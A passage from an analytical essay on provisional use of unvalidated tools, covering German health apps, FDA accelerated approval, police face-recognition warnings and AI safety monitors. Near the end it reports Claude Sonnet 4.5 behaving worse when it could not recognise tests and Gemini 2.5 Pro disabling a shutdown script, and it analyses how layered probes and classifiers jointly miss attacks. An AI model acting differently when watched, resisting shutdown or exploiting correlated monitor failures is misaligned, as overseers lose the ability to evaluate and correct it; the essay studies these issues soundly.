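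The trials took 20 months on average. Only four of the 34 successful apps finished within the standard 12 months, while 15 took exactly 24 and two took longer. The makers evidently worked to the second deadline rather than the first. The longest successful trial lasted 29 months and was for levidex, the most expensive app in the directory. Insurers paid €2,077.40 for each licence until the trial ended, and the negotiated price is now €247.81 for 90 days.

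GKV-Spitzenverband correctly says that the 16 removed apps couldn't show a benefit, but this doesn't mean that 16 studies came out negative. *Provisional Listing of Digital Healthcare Applications Digas Improves Patients' Access to Healthcare*, an earlier analysis of BfArM's published data, gives reasons for 11 removals. BfArM found the evidence insufficient in six cases, the makers withdrew four apps themselves, and one maker didn't finish its study. The makers had to prove that their apps worked, so an app could be removed without proof that it was useless.

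### What the insurers and makers disagree about

The insurers want provisional listing abolished and negotiated prices to apply from the first day. They calculate that they have paid €119 million more than they would have at the average negotiated price. They can't recover the €56 million of this that is from apps' first years, but the makers should eventually repay the other €63 million. In August 2026 the federal association of AOK insurers likewise called for an end to unregulated prices and for stricter proof of benefit (AOK-Bundesverband, *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen*, 2026).

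The makers reply that the scheme's standards are high. Their association, SVDGV, points out in its *DiGA-Report 2025* (2026) that every permanently listed app has been tested in a randomised controlled trial, which assigns patients to the treatment or a comparison group by chance. When the insurers discussed the evidence in their previous report, SVDGV (2025) objected that judging it was BfArM's job and that the insurers hadn't examined the studies. E-HEALTH-COM's *DiGA-Bericht* (2026) reports that another industry association, BVMed, called the insurers' latest conclusions about prices one-sided and complained that the insurers had counted the costs without considering how apps help patients over a whole course of care.

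Much of this argument is about prices, which have little to do with whether an app was on trial. The average initial price was €564 for the 14 apps that had proof from the start and €539 for those that passed a trial later. Abolishing trials would therefore not make the first year cheaper.

The failed apps have cost the insurers fairly little. The insurers spent about €7.5 million on the 16 removed apps in the apps' first years, which is under 2% of the roughly €400 million they have spent on all apps. They may also lose more than €25 million that the makers of removed apps owe them. If they recover none of it, the failed apps will have cost about 8% of the total. These figures leave out any harm to patients who used an ineffective app when they could have had something better.

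The insurers' more worrying complaint is that some makers have advertised apps as having "clinically confirmed effectiveness" while BfArM was still waiting for the proof. Companies also use a short online questionnaire to send patients to a video appointment with a doctor they have never met, who certifies that they need the app. Patients may never consult their usual doctor, who is better placed to judge whether an unproven app is suitable. BfArM and the maker know that the evidence for a provisionally listed app is incomplete, but a patient who has seen the advertisement may believe the app has been proven to work.

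### Accelerated approval of cancer drugs

The FDA grants accelerated approval based on a drug's effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit but isn't one itself. For cancer drugs, this endpoint is usually the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. A drug can shrink tumours without helping patients live longer, for example because the tumours grow back or the side effects are severe. The company must therefore run a confirmatory study, after which the FDA can convert the approval to a regular one or withdraw it.

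The early evidence is often limited. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 102 accelerated cancer drug approvals that later became regular ones. The main studies behind the original approvals had a median of 143 patients, and in 70 of the 102 cases there was no comparison group.

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed up the FDA's decisions. They identified 129 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2023, counting a drug once for each use. Of these, 46 dated from 2013 to 2017, which left more than five years for a confirmatory study. The outcomes look much like those of the German apps:

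| | German apps listed provisionally by the end of 2025 | US cancer drugs with accelerated approval in 2013–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 60 | 46 |
| Made permanent | 34 (57%) | 29 (63%) |
| Removed or withdrawn | 16 (27%) | 10 (22%) |
| Undecided | 10 (17%) | 7 (15%) |

The German scheme reached its decisions faster, since its figures include apps that had been in the directory for only a few months. It was faster partly because apps are easier to study. A few months may be enough to see whether an app relieves depression, but it can take years to find out whether a cancer drug prolongs life.

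### Why more drugs gained full approval than showed a benefit

Of the 46 cancer drugs, 29 (63%) gained regular approval, but only 20 (43%) had improved patients' survival or quality of life in a confirmatory study. Another 19 (41%) had not, and the remaining seven had no results yet. So at least nine drugs gained regular approval without showing either benefit.

This can happen because the FDA may accept another surrogate as confirmation. Liu and colleagues looked at all 48 conversions among the 129 approvals. The FDA based 19 on longer survival and 21 on progression-free survival, which is how long patients live without their cancer getting worse. It based seven on response rates, and in five of those it also considered how long the response lasted. The remaining drug gained regular approval even though its confirmatory study was negative.

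Progression-free survival is more informative to doctors than a response rate, and patients may value a delay in their disease for its own sake. But Tibau and colleagues cite growing evidence that, in most cancers, progression-free survival doesn't reliably predict how long patients live. Confirming one surrogate with another can therefore leave the original doubt in place. Similarly, a second good AUROC can leave doubt about an alarm that nobody has tested at a fixed threshold.

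The 43% may understate or overstate the share of drugs that work. AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) notes that larger or longer studies might find benefits that these studies missed, and that some of the improvements may be too small to matter to patients. Excluding the seven drugs without results raises the share with a confirmed benefit to 51%.

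The pattern also appears outside cancer. AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* describes a study of 50 non-cancer products that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2024. The FDA had converted 19 to full approval, ten of them based on surrogates. Seven of the 19 conversions used the same endpoint as the original approval. Three products had lost their approval, and 28 were still waiting, for a median of 3.7 years so far. Many of these 28 weren't late, because the median planned time for submitting a confirmatory study was 4.6 years.

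### Why confirmatory studies run late

A common criticism of accelerated approval is that companies finish these studies late or never (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Accelerated approval*). Selling the drug makes the study harder to run, because a randomised study needs patients who will accept a chance of not getting the new drug, and few have a reason to once their own doctor can prescribe it. Patients already in the comparison group may leave for the same reason. Hospitals that already depended on sepsis alerts had a similar problem when researchers wanted to test a new alert silently.

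The company also has less reason to hurry, because it already earns income from the drug and could lose that income if the study goes badly. A company that expects good results will still want them soon, but one with doubts can gain from each year of delay.

One solution is to run the study in patients who can't yet get the drug, such as those at an earlier stage of the disease. Companies seem to do this often. In 30 of the 48 conversions from accelerated to regular approval that Liu and colleagues examined, the regular approval was for a different use, often earlier treatment of the same cancer. This approach makes recruitment easier, but there may never be direct evidence of whether the drug helps the patients for whom the FDA first approved it.

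Tibau and colleagues found that drugs took a median of 2.8 years to go from accelerated to regular approval if the confirmatory study was already running when the drug went on sale, and 5.6 years if it wasn't. This doesn't prove that sales slow a study down. The time is counted from accelerated approval, so a study that began two years earlier has a two-year head start even if the approval has no effect on recruitment. Better-organised companies may also start earlier. Whatever the reason for the difference, patients benefit from the head start because they spend less time taking a drug whose benefit is unconfirmed.

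Approvals of drugs that improved survival took a median of 2.2 years to resolve, compared with 3.7 years for the others. A large benefit shows up earlier in a study, so some of this difference is expected. Tibau and colleagues conclude that doctors and patients should treat a delay as a warning sign. The true delays are also longer than these medians, because the researchers left out 34 approvals that were still unresolved.

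### What the reform of December 2022 changed

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to require that a confirmatory study be under way before it grants accelerated approval. AgencyIQ's *FDA’s new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process* notes that the agency had already begun to demand this of some companies. The law also lets the FDA set conditions such as recruitment targets and a completion date, and requires companies to report their progress about every 180 days. If a company doesn't pursue the study diligently, the FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw the drug.

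The FDA's draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) explains how the agency intends to use the first of these powers. A study counts as under way if it has a realistic completion date, is likely to finish on time given the company's progress and plans, and has started to enrol patients. If the FDA expects recruitment to be especially difficult after the drug goes on sale, it may require the company to finish enrolling patients first. It may make exceptions for some rare diseases, or for a drug against an infection that isn't currently spreading.

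An earlier draft, from December 2024, said the FDA would set the conditions for the study no later than the day of approval. According to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, the draft also said the agency wouldn't consider accelerated approval if an adequate study wasn't feasible. Clinical Leader (2026) reported in May that the FDA still hadn't published a final version.

It is too early to say how well the reform works. Cancer drugs have typically taken about three years to move from accelerated to regular approval, so the first drugs approved under the new law are only now reaching that point. Liu and colleagues found that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 during their study, but this isn't good evidence for the reform, because a drug approved in 2017 and withdrawn 3.6 years later was off the market before the law passed. The figures also exaggerate the fall,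 because the study took place too early to observe a drug approved in 2017 being withdrawn after 9.9 years.

The new powers mainly affect when the answer arrives. The FDA can still accept progression-free survival as the answer.

### Which conditions produce the evidence

Provisional use usually leads to a decision, but it supplies little of the evidence. By the end of 2025, German patients had activated prescriptions for apps about 1.6 million times. That number can't show whether an app works, because nobody knows how the same patients would have done without it. The evidence came from separate studies with comparison groups. Since July 2026, makers have had to record how long and how often patients use their apps, but both insurers and makers consider this monitoring bureaucratic and uninformative. Shadow use of a misuse probe has a similar limit, because it doesn't count the misuse that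 the probe fails to detect.

A deadline helps if something happens when it passes. In Germany the maker loses its listing and owes a year or more of income, and all but a few makers got their answer within 24 months. In the United States a drug stays on sale until the FDA or the company acts. How much this matters depends on how long bad products remain in use. Let *q* be the share of provisional products that work, *B* the yearly benefit of having one that does, *s* the number of years by which patients get it sooner, *C* the yearly harm from using one that doesn't work, and *r* the number of years before it is removed. If similar numbers of patients use each product, early sale does more good than harm when

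*q* × *B* × *s* > (1 − *q*) × *C* × *r*

About half the cancer drugs with results showed a benefit, and Tibau and colleagues say that accelerated approval has brought important drugs to patients about three years sooner. Withdrawn drugs stayed on sale for a median of 3.8 years. With these figures, *B* must be at least 1.3 times *C*, which a life-prolonging drug could easily achieve. If withdrawal takes 9.9 years, the minimum rises to 3.3 times *C*. For a drug that gains regular approval without helping anyone, *r* has no obvious limit.

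Individual drugs also differed widely from the average. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, an economic evaluation from December 2025, found that a small number of drugs accounted for most of the years of life gained. Requiring full proof before approving any drug would have delayed those too. This is a good reason to keep accelerated approval and to quickly withdraw drugs that fail.

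Starting the study before the product goes on sale is probably the cheapest improvement, since the company has to pay for the study anyway. It also avoids most of the recruitment problem and shows that the study is feasible while the regulator can still refuse approval. The regulator has less leverage later. Edward Cliff, who co-wrote the 2024 study, told AACR that after conversion the FDA has a harder time getting further trials finished on time or withdrawing a drug.

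Someone other than the maker also has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. The makers of antibody tests validated their own products, and many poor tests went on sale. BfArM, by contrast, rejected the evidence for at least six apps. But an independent judge can set a low standard, as the FDA did when it gave full approval to a drug whose confirmatory study had failed. Before the product goes on sale, the regulator therefore needs to specify which result would count as success. Once patients and companies depend on the product, the regulator is under strong pressure to accept a weaker result.

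## Police warnings that a face match is only a lead

The FDA can make a drug company run a confirmatory study, but no US federal law regulates face recognition, and police departments use it without any comparable study. Most departments instead limit its role by warning officers in writing that they may treat a match as a lead but that it isn't enough for an arrest.

### How a search produces a match

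An officer starts with a probe image, a picture of an unknown person that is often a frame from a security camera. According to *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (King, 2023), the software then finds the face and converts it into a template, a mathematical description of the features. It compares this template with those of stored photographs, such as mugshots and driving licence photos, and gives each comparison a similarity score. The officer gets a list of photographs ranked from highest score to lowest.

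A high score means only that the software rated two faces as similar. It isn't the probability that they belong to the same person, and a score that is high in one company's software may mean little in another's. Some police systems show only photographs that score above a threshold. In Michigan's system, each of two programs returned either 243 photographs or none.

A person then has to choose among the candidates. In the *Videotaped Deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023), a Michigan State Police examiner describes comparing the eyes, nose, mouth and ears in the probe image with those in one photograph after another. She usually finds the person among the first 25 candidates if the probe image is clear, but typically checks up to 150 if it is poor. The detective who asked for the search receives only the candidate she picks.

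Nearly all the candidates that a face search returns are wrong, because the probe image shows only one person, and all of them are wrong if that person isn't in the database. Clare Garvie wrote in a 2023 article for NACDL, an association of defence lawyers, that no study had comprehensively tested the combination of software and human choice that police rely on. James Craig, while he was Detroit's police chief, guessed that the software would misidentify people 96% of the time if police used it by itself.

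This is why police limited how the result could be used. Michigan State Police print a warning at the top of each report that it is "an investigative lead only and is not probable cause to arrest". Probable cause is the legal minimum for an arrest, roughly a reasonable basis for believing that the person committed the crime. OpenAI attached a similar warning to its detector of AI-written text, but the police who read the Michigan warning can put people in jail.

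### The arrest of Robert Williams

On 2 October 2018, a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The security video was dark, and the cap hid part of his face. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU)'s *First Amended Complaint* (2023), the police did nothing with the case for five months. A detective then asked for a face recognition search. The ACLU represented Williams in his lawsuit and wants to ban police use of the technology.

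In March 2019, Coulson used two programs to search a database of about 49 million photographs. They returned 486 candidates in total. The photograph from Robert Williams's expired driving licence was ninth on one list, and he wasn't on the other. His current licence photograph was also in the database, but neither program returned it. A separate search of an FBI database found nobody.

Coulson picked Williams. She rated the probe image as poor and recorded that features including the hairline, ears, eyebrows and jaw were obstructed or not visible. Her supervisor approved the choice four minutes after receiving it.

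The report sent to Detroit carried the warning in capital letters, partly in red, but didn't include the similarity score or the other candidates. The detective therefore knew the match might be wrong, but didn't know that one of the two programs had failed to find Williams.

Donald Bussa, the detective who took over the case, investigated further, as the warning required. He tried to show photographs to staff who had been in the shop, but none of them took part. On 30 July he arranged a photo line-up for Katherine Johnston, a security contractor who had seen the thief only on video. She knew that face recognition had already produced a suspect. She compared the six photographs with a frame from the video she had brought, and after seven minutes she chose Williams.

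Bussa wrote his request for an arrest warrant the same day. He wrote that face recognition "came back with a hit" and that Johnston had identified Williams. He didn't mention that the image was poor, that the licence was expired or that Johnston wasn't an eyewitness. A prosecutor and a magistrate approved the warrant.

Police arrested Williams outside his home on 9 January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the charge. According to the complaint, he was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft, and Bussa had never checked this. The department had banned face recognition searches for non-violent thefts in September 2019, but it didn't apply the policy to searches it had already run.

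Much of this account comes from Williams's lawyers and the experts they hired, and Detroit settled the case without admitting liability. But Craig himself had called the investigation "clearly sloppy".

### Why the line-up was not an independent check

*Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* (Wessler, 2024) argues that the warning can fail even when officers obey it, so Bussa may not have simply ignored it. Officers who obey the warning look for a second piece of evidence, and what they find is often a witness who picks the same man from a line-up.

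The software chose the suspect because he looks like the person in the picture. The police usually choose the other five photographs, called fillers, less exactingly. In Williams's case they came from a collection of saved photographs. If the real thief isn't in the line-up, the software's candidate will probably look most like him to the witness. After a third wrongful arrest in Detroit, the city's police chief accepted that going straight from a match to a line-up could "taint" it.

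In the formula for positive predictive value, the base rate is the probability, before the line-up, that the suspect is guilty, and the false positive rate is the probability that a witness picks him if he is innocent.

In an experiment that Kovera (2023) describes in *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues*, 33% of witnesses picked someone from a line-up that didn't include the culprit, even after hearing that he might not be there. Suppose that a third of witnesses make this mistake with a six-person line-up, that 70% would pick the real thief if he were present, and that the face match alone makes the suspect 10% likely to be guilty:

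| Who attracts the mistaken picks | Chance of picking an innocent suspect | Probability of guilt after a pick |
|---|---|---|
| All six people equally | 6% | 58% |
| Only the suspect | 33% | 19% |
| Only the suspect, who looks so much like the thief that witnesses pick him just as often | 70% | 10% |

In the last row, the witness's identification adds no evidence, but a detective who starts with a 10% suspicion now has a face match and a witness identification that agree.

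Johnston also knew that the police had a suspect. In the same experiment, 78% of witnesses made a mistaken pick when the instructions suggested that the culprit was present. Bussa, who knew which photograph was Williams's, stayed in the room during the line-up. Even a perfectly run line-up couldn't have helped much, because Johnston had no memory of the thief and was comparing the photographs with the same poor video that had produced the match.

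An officer who compares the two photographs himself has the same problem. In several other cases, police had no other confirmation. A second check is useful only if it could clear an innocent man who looks like the culprit, as an alibi, a fingerprint or his phone's location could. Anthropic had this kind of check when it found the faulty training examples behind Claude's Russian answers.

Police sometimes had evidence that contradicted a face match and made the arrest anyway. In 2019, police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks after a face match, although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else.

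### Two counts of wrongful arrests

*Arrested by AI* (The Washington Post, 2025) examined what police do after a face match. It used contracts, news reports and records requests to identify 75 departments that use face recognition. Forty shared records of cases that led to arrests, and 23 of those gave enough detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. In 15 of the 23, officers had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against the department's own policy.

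The newspaper knew of at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States. In April 2026, Yu and Wessler counted fourteen for the ACLU. At least seven of those arrests followed a line-up that included the falsely matched person.

Jason Vernau is on the newspaper's list but not the ACLU's, because the software identified him correctly. He was the man in a bank's security video, but the bank had sent Miami police the wrong clip, and he had been cashing a legitimate cheque for $1,500. He spent three days in jail. Checking the time of the transaction would have prevented his arrest, but more accurate software would not have.

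Neither count gives a rate, because we don't know how many people police have arrested after a match or how many of them were innocent. Police rarely disclose that they ran a search. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) reports that Miami police ran 2,500 searches over four years, in investigations that led to at least 186 arrests. Only about 1 in 16 of the people arrested learned that police had used the technology. The others had no reason to question a match they didn't know about, so some mistakes may remain unknown.

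Even the mistakes that become known can take years to surface. Kimberlee Williams, the fourteenth person on the ACLU's list (no known relation to Robert Williams), went to jail in 2021. The 15 out of 23 departments also aren't a rate of bad arrests, because a department could be among the 15 without making such arrests often.

### How the warning disappears from the record

The prosecutor and magistrate who approve an arrest also need to know that the evidence began with a face match. In Coral Springs, Florida, the police department attached the message "Please do not document this investigative lead" to every search result. Its deputy chief told the newspaper that the department would disclose the source if anyone asked in a criminal case, but a defence lawyer who doesn't know about the search is unlikely to ask.

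A Louisiana detective swore that "a credible source" had pointed him to Randal Quran Reid, but the source was face recognition software. Reid spent six days in jail for a theft in a state he said he had never visited.

In Kimberlee Williams's case, the mention of facial recognition dropped out without anyone having to hide it deliberately. A letter from the ACLU (2026) to one of the Maryland police departments involved includes the documents. On 3 March 2020, a bank's fraud investigator wrote to police in one county that someone "using facial recognition software" had suggested Williams as the suspect. Ten days later he wrote to two other counties that the impostor "was recognized as Kimberlee Williams". A detective copied that phrase into her police report, compared some photographs and sought a warrant.

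A reader of the report would naturally assume that someone who knew Williams had recognised her. But one detective in the first county wrote to colleagues that he didn't know how the bank had identified her and would need separate verification. Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail.

### What Detroit put in place of a warning

Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. The city paid him $300,000, according to White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, and agreed to rules on what officers may do after a match. The agreement is attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024). Its main rules are:

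- Officers may run searches only for violent crimes and the most serious home invasions.
- They need reliable evidence against a suspect, besides the match, before they hold a line-up.
- They may not make an arrest or request a warrant on the strength of a match and a line-up alone.
- Only people who saw the culprit in person may view a line-up. Nobody may tell them about the match, and the officer who shows the photographs must not know which one is the suspect.
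- Two commanding officers must approve the evidence in writing before an arrest.
- Prosecutors must receive the search report if they file charges. It has to describe any faults in the probe image and list other photographs of the same person in the database.

The form still warns that a face match is only a lead, and the warning is longer than before. A detective now also has to name the other evidence and get two signatures, so a supervisor can see whether that evidence exists.

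Several of these rules would have stopped the case against Williams. Shoplifting wouldn't have justified a search, Johnston couldn't have viewed the line-up, and the report would have shown that Williams's current licence photograph was in the database. The department can dismiss officers who break the face recognition rules, and the court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

Before the settlement, Detroit's September 2019 policy told officers to investigate a match further, but this general instruction wasn't enough. In February 2023, officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a match and a line-up. MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit* notes that the department then began to change its rules.

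### The case for the technology and the evidence on the rules

Police value face recognition because a detective with a picture and no name may have nowhere else to start. They say it has helped solve many difficult cases, including the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, where investigators also collected phone locations and social media posts. In Miami, investigations that used it led to more than 50 convictions. The software is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photographs.

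These are good reasons to use a match as a lead, but we can't tell from them how many of the crimes police would have solved anyway, and the Capitol cases had plenty of other evidence. Cases are harder when a blurry video is all the police have. Under Detroit's rules, officers who find nothing else can't make an arrest, so some guilty people will go free. That is a real drawback, but matches from blurry video are also the most likely to be wrong.

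Some officials would leave more to officers' judgement. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested four people after face matches without independently corroborating the matches, and one of the four pleaded guilty to theft. The local prosecutor, Louis Kelly, told The Washington Post that officers must be free to use "common sense and available methods".

A federal judge has since taken a stricter view of another Florence case. Police there arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he wasn't at the bank at the time. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge refused in November to dismiss his lawsuit against the detective. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". According to Osorio's complaint,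 the department's policy already treated a match as only a lead. If other courts agree, detectives who ignore such a policy could be sued personally.

There is little evidence yet on whether Detroit's rules work. The ACLU's list includes three wrongful arrests by Detroit police, none after February 2023. If the city had averaged one such arrest every two years, there would still be about a 20% chance of a gap this long. More recent arrests may also be missing from the list, since Kimberlee Williams's case took five years to appear on it.

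Disclosure rules have clearly worked in at least one city. Colorado passed a law in 2022 requiring police to disclose their use of face recognition, and records from Arvada show that its officers have done so every time. Bans have had more mixed results, because officers in San Francisco and Austin got around theirs by asking neighbouring departments to run searches.

The Detroit settlement also requires an audit of every arrest and arrest warrant that followed a face recognition lead from February 2017 to August 2023, to find out which had independent evidence. The audit should give better figures on how often detectives relied on a match alone when a warning was the only safeguard. Judging the new rules would require repeating the audit on later arrests.

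## The case for early use, for waiting and for conditional use

After its wrongful arrests, Detroit kept using face recognition under rules that a court can enforce, rather than giving up the software or continuing to rely on a printed warning. AI developers have much the same choice with an unvalidated safety tool. They can use it now and improve it as they go, keep it out of real decisions until someone has shown that it works, or use it under conditions that limit the damage if it fails.

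### The case for early use

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks to working on more immediate safety problems. One reason was disappointment with its own and others' progress. In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, the team writes that near-complete understanding still feels far out of reach, but that very incomplete understanding has already been useful for safety.

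If that is right, a developer who insists on a highly reliable tool may wait forever, and will probably release many models in the meantime. The alternatives aren't highly reliable either. A tester who only watches what a model does can't be sure it would do the same outside the test, so it would be odd to demand near-certainty only from interpretability.

The team's main example is the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% on Anthropic's existing tests, but it was about 8% when researchers used steering to suppress the model's recognition of tests. Steering was not well proven for this purpose and only partly solved the problem, but without it the main result would have been the 0% rate, which would have seemed very reassuring.

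This is a good argument for using modestly reliable tools, but a weaker one for using untested tools. Even if no tool ever becomes highly reliable, developers can still measure how reliable each one is before they depend on it. Google, for example, measured its selected probe and found it far from reliable on disguised attacks.

Supporters of early use also argue that developers learn how to improve a tool by using it. The Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It judged them mainly by how accurately they could reconstruct a model's activations and how few features they needed to do so, and now thinks it would have learned much faster by trying them on practical tasks. For example, the team had expected probes built on the autoencoders' features to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but found this largely false when it tested them.

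But a developer can run that kind of test, or a month of shadow use, without acting on the results. Developers learn more from real use when outsiders find failures that their own staff didn't think of. Amazon's researchers did this with Fable 5, and Anthropic trained a new classifier in response. Developers learn much less from real use when failures are silent, as the prescriptions for German health apps showed.

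In a companion post, Google DeepMind's team says that seeing whether other people adopt a tool gives a researcher useful feedback. It adds that this feedback is of little use if people adopt the tool because they find interpretability exciting, rather than to find out whether it helps.

### What a second layer adds

Neel Nanda, the team's leader, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes" and that safety needs "a portfolio of different things". His team suggests probes as a low-compute first layer of monitoring. It also describes interpretability tools as "decorrelated" from other methods, meaning they tend to fail on different cases, so a tool that misses a lot could still be worth adding.

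Suppose two tools each miss 20% of harmful cases, and a flag from either is enough to stop a case. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of harmful cases. If they fail on the same cases, both miss 20%, and the second tool has added nothing. Between these extremes, the result depends on the correlation *ρ* between their misses. With miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂,

missed by both = *m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

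For these two tools, the joint miss rate is 4% plus *ρ* times 16%. A correlation of 0.25 doubles the rate from 4% to 8%, and a correlation of 0.5 triples it to 12%. The correlation can also be negative if each tool is strong where the other is weak, and the joint miss rate is then below 4%.

Google's results for disguised attacks show how much it can matter whether two tools miss the same attacks. The selected probe missed 42.5% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%. If both checked every request and their errors were independent, about 9% of disguised attacks would get past both. If the probe missed everything Flash missed, the figure would stay at 20.7%. Anthropic's evidence that its probe and a separate classifier make partly different mistakes is encouraging, but it doesn't show that their errors are independent.

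The 4% figure also assumes that both tools check every case. In Claude, the second classifier examines only what the probe flags, so a harmful request has to set off both before the system refuses it. The table compares the two arrangements for tools that each miss 20% of harmful cases and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones:

| How the tools work together | Where they make errors | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases stopped |
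|---|---|---|---|
| Both check everything, and either can stop a case | Independently | 4% | 2% |
| Both check everything, and either can stop a case | On the same cases | 20% | 1% |
| The second checks only what the first flags | Independently | 36% | 0.01% |
| The second checks only what the first flags | On the same cases | 20% | 1% |

Putting a screen that uses little compute in front of a better check reduces compute use and false alarms, but it can only add misses. Developers can keep the added misses low by setting the screen's threshold low, as Anthropic does. If the probe missed only 5% of harmful requests and the classifier missed 20% of those it saw, the pair would miss 24%. That is slightly worse than running the classifier on everything, though the increase is small relative to the compute saved. The argument that layers catch each other's misses therefore supports adding a probe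 alongside an existing check, but not in front of it.

Adding more tools helps little if some harmful cases get past all of them. Suppose each tool misses 20% of harmful cases, half of which every other tool also misses, and that the tools' remaining errors are independent. Two tools together then miss 11% of harmful cases, and three miss 10%. If all their errors were independent, three tools would miss only 0.8%.

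Attackers look for cases where several layers of defence fail together. Someone who has found a way to disguise an attack from a probe will keep using it while trying to get past the next layer. A developer who measures the correlation between the layers' failures on a fixed set of attacks may therefore underestimate it.

Measuring how often two tools miss the same attack is worthwhile, and fairly easy for misuse. The developer runs both tools on the same known attacks and counts how many get past both. If 4 out of 100 do, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%, so a precise answer takes several hundred attacks. Measurement is harder for a model's hidden goals, because the only known cases are faults that researchers planted. The Google DeepMind team accepts that nobody has a robust way to measure how much an interpretability technique adds to a complicated scheme for controlling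 a model.

### The case for waiting

A useful tool can still leave people less safe if they relax other checks because of it. Suppose human reviewers catch 70% of a certain kind of problem. A new tool that catches 40%, with independent errors, would raise the total to 82%. But if the reviewers trust the tool and become half as effective, catching 35%, the total falls to 61%. The total is lower than it was without the tool whenever the reviewers' own rate drops below 50%.

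Nobody measured this effect in any of the cases above, so we don't know how large it is. But there are signs of it, such as people wanting a positive antibody test as permission to stop taking precautions.

False assurance can also last a long time, because many safety tools fail silently. Barez and colleagues give the example of steering, which can stop working on a new kind of input without producing an error. The model then goes back to behaving as it did before steering, or does something worse. Ordinary classifiers can also disappear unnoticed, as Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did for its contractors.

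Good test results can create false confidence in a safety tool. The Google DeepMind team warns that a lie detector might catch only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. Such a detector would score very well on a benchmark full of these admissions but miss real strategic deception.

Even careful interpretability research can be wrong in ways that take years to discover. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers published an explanation in 2023 of how small neural networks did a type of algebra they had learned. A second group argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 a third group found both incomplete. The networks were tiny compared with Claude or Gemini, and nobody had a commercial reason to accept the first explanation.

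Money and staff are limited too. Barez and colleagues worry that heavy investment in interpretability could delay safeguards that work on a model's behaviour. Training one type of interpretability tool for a model with 9 billion parameters can already take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips. This objection is fair for the most ambitious methods, but it hardly applies to cheap tools such as linear probes.

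A better reason to wait is that early use can make later testing harder, as it did for sepsis alerts and cancer drugs. Once customers and regulators have accepted a safety tool, its developer also has less to gain from a study that might show the tool doesn't work.

Despite these risks, Barez and colleagues think that waiting for full understanding could be a trap for developers. The clearest supporters of waiting in these cases are the FDA officials Shuren and Stenzel, who came to regret letting companies sell unreviewed antibody tests. Waiting would have done little harm there, because the first authorised test was only about two weeks away.

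Delaying a safety tool does much more harm if the danger it addresses is not delayed too. A developer that holds back an unproven monitor but releases the model anyway loses a partial check and gains nothing. Waiting makes sense if the release is also delayed, as in Anthropic's pause of November 2026, or if an older safeguard already covers the same risk.

### The case for conditional use

Most of the harm in these cases came from people doing too much based on one result. Conditions on use are meant to prevent this while keeping some of the benefit of early use. A fairly complete set of conditions would limit what people can do based on a result, set a deadline for better evidence, and have someone other than the tool's maker judge that evidence.

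The Google DeepMind team proposes this kind of limit for interpretability, calling for "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". Researchers would try to explain one suspicious act by a model, not prove that the model is safe in general.

Researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model complied every time. This cleared the model of resisting shutdown on purpose, but only in one situation, and the explanation was one that an experiment could have disproved.

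Narrow incrimination is a safer rule for models than for people. A false accusation against Gemini wastes a few days of some researchers' time, while a false facial recognition match put Robert Williams in custody for about 30 hours. When the accused is a person, the rule also has to limit what the accuser may do next, as it now does in Detroit.

Developers also have to take into account the decisions they make because a tool exists. Even if a rule allows Fable 5's classifiers only to switch a user to a weaker model, the classifiers are still Anthropic's reason for releasing Fable 5.

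A validation deadline needs a consequence. Removal by default has worked reasonably well for German health apps, where patients go back to their usual care if the regulator, BfArM, removes an app. It is the wrong consequence for a monitor. If a developer switched off a misuse probe because the evidence for it was late, users would get the same model with less protection. It makes more sense for the developer to lose whatever the tool allowed it to do. If the evidence for a screen didn't arrive in time, the developer would limit the model to vetted users again and keep the screen on.

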